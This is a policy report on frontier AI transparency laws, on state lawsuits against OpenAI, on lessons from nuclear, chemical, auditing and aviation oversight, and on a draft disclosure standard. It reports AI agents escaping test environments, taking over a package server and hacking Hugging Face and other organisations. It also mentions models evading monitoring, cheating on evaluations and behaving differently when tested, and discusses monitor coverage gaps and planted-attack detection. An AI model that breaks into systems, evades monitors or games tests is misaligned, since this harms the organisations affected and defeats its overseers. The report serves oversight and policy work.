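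OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, before any of these deadlines would have passed, so the laws would not have sped up disclosure in that case. OpenAI had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September. A 72-hour rule would have required a report at least 26 days earlier, and a 15-day rule at least 14 days earlier. But a report to California or New York would not necessarily have reached Australia.

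OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the earlier takeover of OpenAI's own package server, which was one of the best warnings that something worse might happen.

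### What officials still have to decide

The Carnegie Endowment, a policy research organisation, describes the approach behind California's SB 53 as "trust but verify". Companies design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and officials check the companies' claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that much depends on choices the state makes in the law's early years.

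By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine the companies it covers. A fixed threshold of computing power is simple to apply, but a company might build a dangerous model with less. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, which matters because developers often keep secret how much computing power they use in training.

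The statute also leaves open how detailed the frameworks must be. It requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which could mean a precise test procedure or a few vague paragraphs. If officials accept vague frameworks at the start, they may find it hard to demand better ones later. Very specific requirements could become outdated as models change, but officials could at least insist that companies state who must act, when, and what evidence the companies will keep.

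The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public. It could easily miss something important if it gave public reports low priority, since Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected and announced the July attack.

Singer and colleagues also want California to improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own research. These priorities are sensible, and the first two respond to the law's failure to cover the summer's attacks. The report's contributors also have some influence over what happens next. One of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project now works at OpenAI. This may help the report's ideas spread, though it also shows how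 often people move between the regulators and the companies.

California has begun to address the shortage of outside checkers. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two bills that created the first state framework for independent AI auditing, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. The state's main proposals on auditing were SB 813 and AB 1405. As first introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have set up a system for auditors to enrol with the state and for the public to report misconduct by them.

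Neither original proposal would have required frontier developers to hire an auditor. Enrolling auditors could still make it easier to exclude bad ones, and a legal defence could persuade companies to seek certification. But a generous defence could make matters worse if companies chose the least demanding certifier.

AI Central objects that audits and similar duties favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff, and do nothing about the weak test environments behind the Hugging Face attack. The first point is fair, although SB 53 limits the burden by applying most duties only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. On the second, an audit might have found the weakness if auditors had tried to break out of the test environments, though a review of documents alone would probably have missed it.

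### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models only since August 2026, and it has begun by requesting information from companies. It can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. It can also test a model itself and, if necessary, restrict its availability or withdraw it from the market.

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened a probe of leading AI developers. An authority can open a probe or request information without having found a violation.

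State attorneys general have moved faster against OpenAI. In August, Pennsylvania joined 14 other states in seeking answers about the Hugging Face attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then issued a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served his own in September and sued on 16 November.

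California's two main legal grounds are public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a community's health or safety, and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Lecher (2026), in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of testing a dangerous product without proper oversight while misleading the public about it.

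*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Lecher, CBS News and Associated Press, 2026) does not mention any claim under SB 53. This fits the state's earlier view that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. SB 53 could still play a part in the argument, because the Unfair Competition Law lets plaintiffs rely on violations of other statutes. But the state's main case appears to rest on much older and broader law, which does not require 50 victims or $1 billion in damage.

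Bonta also alleges that "the true extent" of OpenAI's violations and the future risk is unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". According to the complaint, OpenAI publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told investigators about more than 80. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

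If the figures are right, the public had heard about no more than a third of the incidents investigators knew of. The investigators also complain that they received few details. The complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), describes OpenAI's answers to subpoenas as "just a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A subpoena can compel a company to hand over records that no public document would contain, but the company can resist, and the dispute may take months to resolve.

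OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesperson said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, and would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI has a point about its rivals, since Anthropic's models also broke into real systems. OpenAI has also published more about the Hugging Face attack than any law required. But neither fact explains why investigators lack details of the other incidents.

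The state is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted each misled customer separately. For OpenAI, the more important threat is probably an order to change how it tests models. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

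Four non-profit groups had sued more developers four days earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Unlike the attorney general, the groups must show that they lost money or property, as this law requires of private plaintiffs. They could not sue under New York's new Act instead because, as IRMI notes, it gives private parties no right to sue.

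### Whether federal law could override the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only days later, according to National Law Review.

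An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. As JD Supra explains, a challenge would require further action by a federal agency or a court. The government might argue that a state law obstructs interstate commerce or conflicts with federal policy, but companies should meanwhile assume that the state laws apply. Congress could override state laws more directly. In November 2025, 36 state attorneys general urged Congress not to do so through the annual defence bill.

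A single federal law would spare companies from preparing different reports for each state, which is a reasonable aim. Its effect on transparency would depend on what it replaced. For example, a federal duty to publish a framework would reduce transparency if it also abolished Illinois's audits, whereas a federal audit requirement could extend them to the whole country.

SB 53 already offers a way to reduce duplication. California can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. A company that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also violates SB 53.

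## How other hazardous industries built shared rules

Nuclear power, chemicals, auditing and aviation each developed safety or quality rules that apply across competing companies after a disaster or a scandal. The rules differ mainly in who checks compliance and what happens to companies that don't comply.

| | Nuclear power (INPO) | Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Auditing (PCAOB) | Aviation (incident reports) |
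|---|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the rules | Three Mile Island accident, 1979 | Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Enron and WorldCom scandals, 2001–02 | Airliner crash near Washington, 1974 |
| Who wrote them | An institute that the operators founded | The industry's trade association | A board that Congress created | The US aviation regulator |
| What inspectors could see | Plants, staff and records, in confidence | Nothing before 2002; companies assessed themselves | Audit firms' files and quality controls | Only what pilots and others reported |
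| What a breach could cost | Insurance, or a shutdown by the regulator | Membership, in theory | Fines, or the right to audit listed companies | A fine or a suspended licence, unless the pilot reported the mistake |
| What changed | Far fewer emergency shutdowns | No measurable benefit from membership | Better audits, according to most studies | More shared warnings; effect on accidents hard to isolate |

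### Nuclear operators inspect each other

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission said that meeting the government's requirements was not enough. It urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979.

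An accident at one nuclear plant threatened every operator, because it could turn the public against nuclear power and lead the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to tighten the rules for everyone. The Price-Anderson Act also requires all operators to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own liability insurance covers. Devanney, who writes a newsletter on nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and argues that it drove the industry to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

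INPO sends 15 to 20 people, some of whom work for other operators, to each plant about every two years, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). They watch staff during simulator exercises and examine areas such as maintenance, radiation protection and leadership. INPO then privately gives the company's chief executive a rating for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). In 2007, it had about 360 staff and a budget of $81.6 million to cover 27 members. By comparison, METR has six employees inside Anthropic.

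INPO keeps its reports confidential. It told GAO that publishing them would make staff less candid and encourage companies to aim only for the legal minimum. This is plausible, but a voluntary scheme can leave the public less informed even as it makes plants safer. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In the early 1980s, the NRC had also cut back one type of special inspection because INPO was doing similar work.

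If a company ignores INPO, the institute's chief executive first contacts the company and can then go to its board. INPO can also suspend the company's membership, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance, though it had never done so by 2007. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the operators own, checks INPO's reports for problems that could make a plant uninsurable. NRC inspectors read the reports too, but under the agency's procedures in 1990, they could not keep copies or base regulatory action on them.

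Claims Journal (2010) credits the success of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to the involvement of top executives and to tough private reviews, rather than to penalties or federal authority. But executives may have taken the reviews seriously because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) might act on them. INPO has twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

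In the early 1980s, a typical US nuclear plant ran at 63 per cent of its capacity and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median plant ran above 91 per cent, and most plants had no such shutdowns. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the main study of INPO, calls the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO, because every operator joined and the NRC was changing its own rules at the same time. Operators also had a commercial reason to improve, since a plant that rarely shuts down sells more electricity.

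More recent figures are reassuring. The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, which INPO helped write, lists only two "abnormal occurrences" at commercial reactors between 2007 and 2023. Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the NRC's top performance category.

Still, both INPO and the NRC have missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accuses the NRC of favouring the industry and of leaving some high-priority safety issues unresolved for nearly 20 years.

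### Chemical companies assess themselves

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later, the main US trade association launched Responsible Care and required all members to take part. Nash studied environmental codes in several industries and found that trade associations impose them only where the public sees an industry as untrustworthy or unsafe.

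Responsible Care contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. One code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much. Companies assessed their own progress each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that it had not yet expelled any.

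King and Lenox used data on the toxic emissions that US factories must report by law. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. 130 of those companies were members in 1990, and 160 were in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and type of production.

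Members started out dirtier than similar companies and improved more slowly. This doesn't prove that joining made them worse. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, membership no longer had a statistically significant effect, partly because few companies joined or left during the study. They were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, but more confident that it had not helped.

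The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after 1990, but only among companies outside Responsible Care. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to non-members. If so, joining protected companies from pressure that might have made them clean up faster.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticise the earlier study's data on output and point out that companies chose whether to join. A company might join because it was struggling to cut pollution, or because it was about to do so anyway. To deal with this, they predicted membership partly from conditions at a company's other plants. If local rules forced a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, joining would become cheaper, but its plant in Louisiana would have no direct reason to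 pollute less.

They also found, using data on 2,735 plants up to 2001, that membership did not reduce pollution. In several versions of the analysis, membership raised air pollution relative to a plant's size by 7 to 9 per cent, which would cancel roughly a year of the average plant's progress. The association introduced independent certification in 2002, so neither study can show whether the stricter programme works better.

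*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses three common problems with self-regulation programmes. Poor performers may join to improve their image, members may do less than they promised because nobody checks, and other companies may benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing. The Seoul commitments on AI had at least the second problem, as Z.ai's missing safety framework shows.

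### Auditors lose control of their own inspections

Until 2002, large US audit firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a favourable review around the time that Enron, an energy company Andersen audited, collapsed in December 2001. Andersen soon collapsed too, and its rivals took over many of its clients, so audit firms had less reason than nuclear operators to worry about each other's failures.

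Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The board registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms (SEC, 2026). A firm that loses its registration can't audit companies listed in the United States. The board publishes many of its findings, but it keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body to oversee AI auditors.

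Some foreign governments have blocked the board's inspectors, so researchers can compare auditors the board can inspect with those it can't. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* finds that audits are better where inspectors have access. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examines foreign auditors' work for non-U.S.-listed companies in 55 countries. The first inspection improved audits more than the threat of inspection had. This suggests that a regulator needs to use its inspection power regularly.

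Inspections also seem to make auditors more willing to deliver bad news. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) finds that auditors gave more unfavourable opinions on companies' internal controls after inspectors reported more failures in audits of those controls. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* finds that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings once inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that most of the evidence favours inspections, though it notes that the model has strong critics.

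Customers may have done less to enforce the rules. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier research that found little evidence of US companies leaving an auditor after a bad inspection report. They think penalties and damage to auditors' careers matter more. But Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* says that the directors who oversee audits do use the reports to compare audit firms.

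An oversight body can also weaken over time. The PCAOB took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, and the SEC cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million. Its new chairman spent 40 years at EY, one of the firms it inspects, and plans to change how inspections work (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). Inspection results have recently improved at the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*) and across a broader group (Bramwell, 2026, *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says*). The audits may be better, but gentler inspections would produce the same trend.

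### Pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a confidential reporting system in 1975. Pilots had good reason not to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to receive the reports instead. NASA removes identifying details, sends out warnings and adds reports to a public database. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't impose a fine or suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

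The number of reports can't show whether flying has become safer, because a rise might mean more mistakes or more honest reporting. Air travel has become much safer since the 1970s, but better aircraft, training and air traffic control have all contributed. The system has clearly helped people share warnings, as they failed to do before the TWA crash.

Aviation's incident reporting system might be harder to copy in AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so a report without names can be useful and still protect the person who wrote it. There are so few frontier developers that readers could often guess which one had an incident. The FAA's leniency could still be a useful model for AI regulators, who also risk discouraging companies from looking for mistakes.

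### Which conditions frontier AI meets

In the three more successful cases, people outside the company received evidence about its mistakes, and a public authority could punish serious failures. Responsible Care had neither feature in the years the two studies cover. Four cases are too few to prove that these features caused the better results, but they fit King and Lenox's view that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders".

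Companies cooperate more easily when there are few of them, which is largely the case in frontier AI. The AI Safety Index grades only nine developers, compared with INPO's 27 members. But every US nuclear operator belonged to INPO, while no AI pledge covers all nine developers, and a new company can enter the field without a licence. Cooperation doesn't always require a small number of companies, as the aviation system shows.

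Shared reputational damage gives companies a reason to start a programme, as Bhopal did with Responsible Care, but it did not make that programme effective. In AI, an incident involving one developer only partly damages the others. The attack on Hugging Face led to lawsuits and investigations aimed mainly at OpenAI, though some also covered its rivals. Anthropic still went public within four months of disclosing its own models' break-ins. A much worse accident might hurt every developer, but no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act requires them to share the cost.

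Governments already have some strong powers to hold in reserve. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the market, and the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended. But governments have much less information about AI companies than the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has inspectors at every nuclear power plant, has about the industry it oversees. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act don't provide for government inspectors stationed inside AI companies.

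Frontier AI also lacks agreed measures of safety. Nuclear operators can count emergency shutdowns, which are hard to hide, but the number of AI incidents depends on how hard a company looks for them and what it counts. Tests of models are less reliable than tests of equipment, because a model may behave differently when its situation looks like a test. Good measures are not enough on their own, though. The chemical industry had public data on emissions, but Responsible Care did not require companies to cut them to any particular level.

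The pace of technical change is an even bigger problem. INPO can visit a plant every two years because the reactor will probably have changed little by the next visit. Four leading AI developers together release a new model almost every week, and METR's findings about companies' internal agents were already becoming outdated when it published them. An AI inspectorate on INPO's schedule would spend much of its time describing systems that companies had already replaced.

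### Nuclear operators were not in a race

Above all, nuclear operators did not compete to build the next reactor first. Most sold electricity in their own regions, often at prices that regulators controlled. A plant that closed for repairs lost money, but its owner did not expect another operator to gain a permanent lead. An AI developer that pauses may expect a rival to gain such a lead, and the temptation to race can then outweigh the benefits of joint restraint.

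This also makes it harder for AI developers to share what they learn. In 1990, INPO warned operators about problems with a type of pressure-relief valve that had been set incorrectly at three plants. The plants gave up no important advantage by letting others learn from their mistakes. An AI developer that explains how its training produced unusually persistent agents might help rivals prevent the same problem, but could also teach them how to build more capable agents.

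Competitors can still cooperate on safety. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) says nuclear plant operators continued to share safety information after deregulation made some of them compete to sell electricity. But they were competing with plants that already existed, so a safety warning was unlikely to help a rival build a better one.

Auditing may be a better model for an industry in which companies compete hard, because audit firms can't gain an advantage by refusing inspections. The PCAOB's experience also suggests one way to reach companies abroad. China had long refused to let the board inspect its auditors, but it granted access in 2022, after Congress threatened in 2020 to remove Chinese companies from US stock exchanges. The threat worked because those companies wanted American investors. A similar threat would probably have less effect on a developer such as DeepSeek,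 which publishes its model weights for anyone to download.

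## What a shared standard would have to contain

Frontier AI would need a written standard before outsiders could check companies as they do in nuclear power and auditing. Each requirement would have to specify what the company must do, what evidence would show it has done so, and who receives that evidence. A topic such as "monitor internal agents" would not be enough, because a company with almost any monitoring could claim to do it.

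The draft below covers disclosure and combines published proposals with some illustrative deadlines. Conduct needs separate rules, because a company could disclose everything and still behave recklessly.

| Part | Draft requirement | Evidence | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Report on every model that staff use for AI research, testing, security or infrastructure, at least every 90 days and within 14 days of a major change in risk | Dated list of models, users and permissions, checked against computing records | Full report to auditor and regulator; summary to the public |
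| Test reports | State the model version, active safeguards, scoring method, uncertainty, human comparison and the result that would have changed the conclusion | Test records and a sample question | Public; dangerous details to the auditor |
| Incidents | Classify each incident by fixed definitions, meet its deadline and state how many records staff searched | Logs, alerts and closed cases | Affected organisations, regulator, peers and public, at different times |
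| Evaluators | Give them the same access as internal risk assessors, log every refusal and leave the conclusions to them | Contract, access log and statement of interests | Regulator and public |
| Redactions | Give the place, category and reason for each removal | Full version, kept for five years | Notes to the public; full version to the regulator on request |
| Staff reports | Let staff and contractors take safety concerns to the board, auditor or regulator, whatever their contracts say | Contract templates, interviews and the outcome of each report | Auditor; yearly totals to the public |

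### Which models and companies it covers

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single format for reports on internal use that would suit the laws of California, New York and the European Union. A company would report on any internal system that posed more risk than anything the company had released. A system might pose more risk because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or comes from a new training method that makes misalignment harder to rule out. The research prototype behind the Hugging Face attack would probably have required a report, because OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent.

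Under this test, a company that releases riskier models raises its own baseline, so it has fewer internal models to report. In their paper on internal deployments, Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by covering any model that does "privileged" work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if the public can use it too. Their scope is better for a shared standard, since a model with access to training systems can do damage that the same model could not do in a public app. The standard could still use the comparison with released models to determine how detailed each report must be.

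Delaney and colleagues tie their deadlines to the company's safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. If a change undermines that argument, the company has 14 days to update it. A quarterly report covers small changes that add up. Charnock and colleagues warn that frequent triggers could lead companies to rush their reports, so routine updates should be short.

A standard also needs a rule for which companies it covers. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), California's expert group warned that thresholds based on a company's characteristics, such as its number of employees, could miss important developers. The group thought training compute might be the most attractive threshold. SB 53 also sets a revenue threshold for most duties, which spares small companies paperwork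 but could exempt a company with a very dangerous model from those duties.

The cost to small companies is a fair objection. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up its reporting. They think later reports will be fairly cheap for developers that already write system cards. A small developer that does not write them would pay proportionately more. Shared templates would reduce the cost, as would letting companies with few internal agents file shorter reports.

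Some facts should not be made public, or at least not immediately. Charnock and colleagues point out that if a company disclosed a sudden shift of computing power to internal AI research, its rivals might speed up their own, which could intensify the race that transparency was supposed to slow. An auditor could see the exact figures, and the public could see a rough index some months later. The four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues prioritise carry less of this risk: the behaviours a company monitors for, how its internal models' abilities differ from its public ones', what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews. The last is particularly useful because an auditor can check the number against the company's records.

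### Common units for test reports

Researchers have already written much of the standard for dangerous-capability tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The criteria cover, for example, how many questions the test had, which safeguards were on, how human experts scored and what result would have disproved the company's conclusion.

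In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. No report included a sample question or stated concretely what would have disproved its conclusions.

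These omissions can change what a reader believes. All three reports included results from versions of the same virology test. In OpenAI's version, the model had to pick one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent. When the test's developer, SecureBio, used a harder version in which the model had to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. A reader of OpenAI's report alone could easily have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1.

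Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect, because the experts took a harder version of one test, but it is a much better guide to danger than a comparison with an older model.

The three companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, so they could not have used it as a guide. Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports would probably do worse. All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, but they had to settle a few disagreements by majority vote. Reviewers who know the standard less well might disagree more often.

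A company could also earn full marks under STREAM for a useless test if it described the test well. McCaslin and colleagues are clear that STREAM covers the quality of reporting, not the quality of the tests. A shared standard should therefore let outside evaluators choose some of the tests.

The most common objection to publishing test details is that they could help someone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company leave those details out of its report, show them to an independent third party, and include that party's statement in the report. This works well for test questions and laboratory protocols, but the risk of helping someone build a weapon is rarely a reason to omit the number of questions or the margin of error.

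McCaslin and colleagues think it would be relatively simple to extend STREAM to cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Tests of agents would need at least one new rule, on how to count attempts in which the model cheated, because METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that choice. Two companies that counted these attempts differently could publish very different numbers for equally capable models.

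### Incident classes and deadlines

Incident classes based on what the AI system did would cover attacks like the one on Hugging Face, which fell below SB 53's threshold. Staff could also apply these classes more easily while they were still working out the consequences.

| Class | What happened | Deadline from when staff have reason to suspect it |
|---|---|---|
| A | An AI system entered another organisation's systems, or took its data, without permission | Affected organisation: 24 hours. Regulator: 72 hours. Public: 15 days |
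| B | An AI system took control of the company's own infrastructure or evaded its monitoring | Regulator: 72 hours. Auditor and peers: 14 days. Public: quarterly total |
| C | An AI system tried to do either of these and failed | Auditor: 30 days. Peers and public: quarterly total |

Under class A, OpenAI would have had to warn Services Australia by 13 August, 28 days before it did. Class B would have covered the takeover of OpenAI's package server, which responders discovered on 5 July. If the responders had reason to suspect that an agent was involved, OpenAI would have had to tell the regulator by 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Telling the regulator might not have prevented the attack, but someone outside the company could have asked why the evaluations had resumed.

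Inside Global Tech notes that California's expert group expected two difficulties with such schemes: defining an adverse event and giving governments enough resources to monitor the reports. Sending near misses to the auditor in batches would reduce the regulator's workload, but officials would still have to read what they receive. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sensibly checks separately whether an official reporting channel exists, whether it covers near misses, and whether officials have published records of handling specific incidents.

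With each quarterly total, the company should also report how many agent runs it searched and how, since ten near misses in a million runs may reflect better practice than none in a thousand.

### Evaluators, redactions and staff

Anthropic's agreement with METR meets much of the draft's access requirement, and the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions would supply most of the rest. Neither prevents a company from choosing an evaluator it expects to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for favourable auditors. An overseer could go further by assigning evaluators from an approved list. The statement of interests should cover free computing credits as well as payments, since even METR has accepted free tokens from developers.

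Companies have reason to worry about giving outsiders more access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares six types of access, from simple queries to the computing infrastructure, with seven security risks. The risks include theft of the model, stolen passwords and accounts that still work after an evaluation ends. The paper assigns each protective measure to the developer, the evaluator or both. A standard could turn many of these measures into simple checks, such as whether every evaluator's account has an expiry date. Google supported the project and staff from AI companies took part, which may have led the paper to emphasise developers' concerns, but evaluators need these protections too.

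The redaction rule could build on METR's practice of stating whether redactions affected its conclusions. The statement in its Frontier Risk Report covers all four companies together and doesn't show how much each one redacted. Under the draft, a reader would see a note such as "two paragraphs, trade secret, affects the estimate of research speed". Trade-secret redactions could expire after a year unless the company renewed them, since most details of how a company trained a model lose their commercial value as the model ages.

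Delaney and colleagues would put details of a company's defences against its own staff, such as its vetting criteria, in a confidential annex for regulators, because a malicious employee could use them. They also suggest considering whether a misbehaving AI system might read a published report and learn how to avoid detection.

The rule on staff reports should cover everyone who works with the models, including contractors and people whose job isn't safety. An auditor could check it by reading the company's standard contracts and interviewing randomly chosen staff. Publishing the number of reports each year, and how many led to a change, would show whether anyone uses the channel. If a company receives only one or two reports, the overseer could combine its total with other companies' to protect the people who reported.

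### What "our internal agents are monitored" would have to say

A company could truthfully write that it monitors its internal agents even if it monitored only one in a hundred. Delaney and colleagues propose that companies report what fraction of known bad behaviour their AI monitors catch and how often they raise false alarms. A full claim would also state what share of activity is monitored, how quickly the company responds to alerts, and when the claim expires.

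| Element | What the company would state for October | How an outsider would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Monitors read 97.1% of 10 million agent actions: 99% in coding, 95% in research and 40% in cybersecurity tests | Compare the monitoring records with separate network and computing logs |
| Detection | Monitors flagged 170 of 200 planted attacks | Evaluators plant the attacks without telling staff when |
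| False alarms | Monitors flagged 0.1% of harmless actions | Evaluators review a random sample of alerts |
| Response | The company stopped the agent within 20 minutes of the attack in 153 of the 170 flagged cases | Compare the times of the attack and the stop |
| Validity | The claim expires on 31 January, or when staff start using a more capable model or change the monitors | Read the change log |

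The breakdown by activity is essential. Suppose coding accounts for 8 million actions, research for 1.8 million and cybersecurity tests for 200,000. The tests make up only 2 per cent of all actions but 41 per cent of the unmonitored ones. A company that published only its overall monitoring rate would look excellent even though its most dangerous work was largely unmonitored.

If real attacks resembled the planted ones, the company would stop about 76 per cent of attacks by coding agents in time (0.99 × 0.85 × 0.9). In cybersecurity tests, it would stop only 31 per cent. With 200 planted attacks, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79 to 89 per cent, and it could be much lower for attacks the evaluators did not think of.

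Auditors need the false-alarm rate to judge whether the response time is believable. Even a rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 9,700 alerts a month, or 313 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 26 hours of work a day. An auditor who found only one reviewer on duty would ask how the company could respond in 20 minutes. The company could reduce the workload by making its monitors less sensitive, but it would then catch fewer attacks, so it must report its false-alarm and detection rates together.

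The coverage figure has to come from records outside the monitoring system because, as METR's test at Anthropic showed, a system can't count traffic it doesn't recognise. Response time should be measured from when the agent acts, whereas OpenAI's 30-minute target starts only once its system has flagged the activity.

The company could safely publish the statements it makes in this table. Only the evaluators and auditors should see the designs of the planted attacks, since a model that had learned them in training might avoid those attacks and try others.

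### Rules for conduct

The hypothetical company has now publicly disclosed that it would probably miss most attacks that began in its cybersecurity tests, but disclosure rules alone would let it continue as before.

| Decision | Draft rule | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Finish the required tests before wide use, and give agents tools only for activities where monitors cover at least 95% of actions | Head of safety, in writing |
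| Release | Give outside evaluators at least 20 working days and answer each serious finding first | Chief executive, with any dissent on record |
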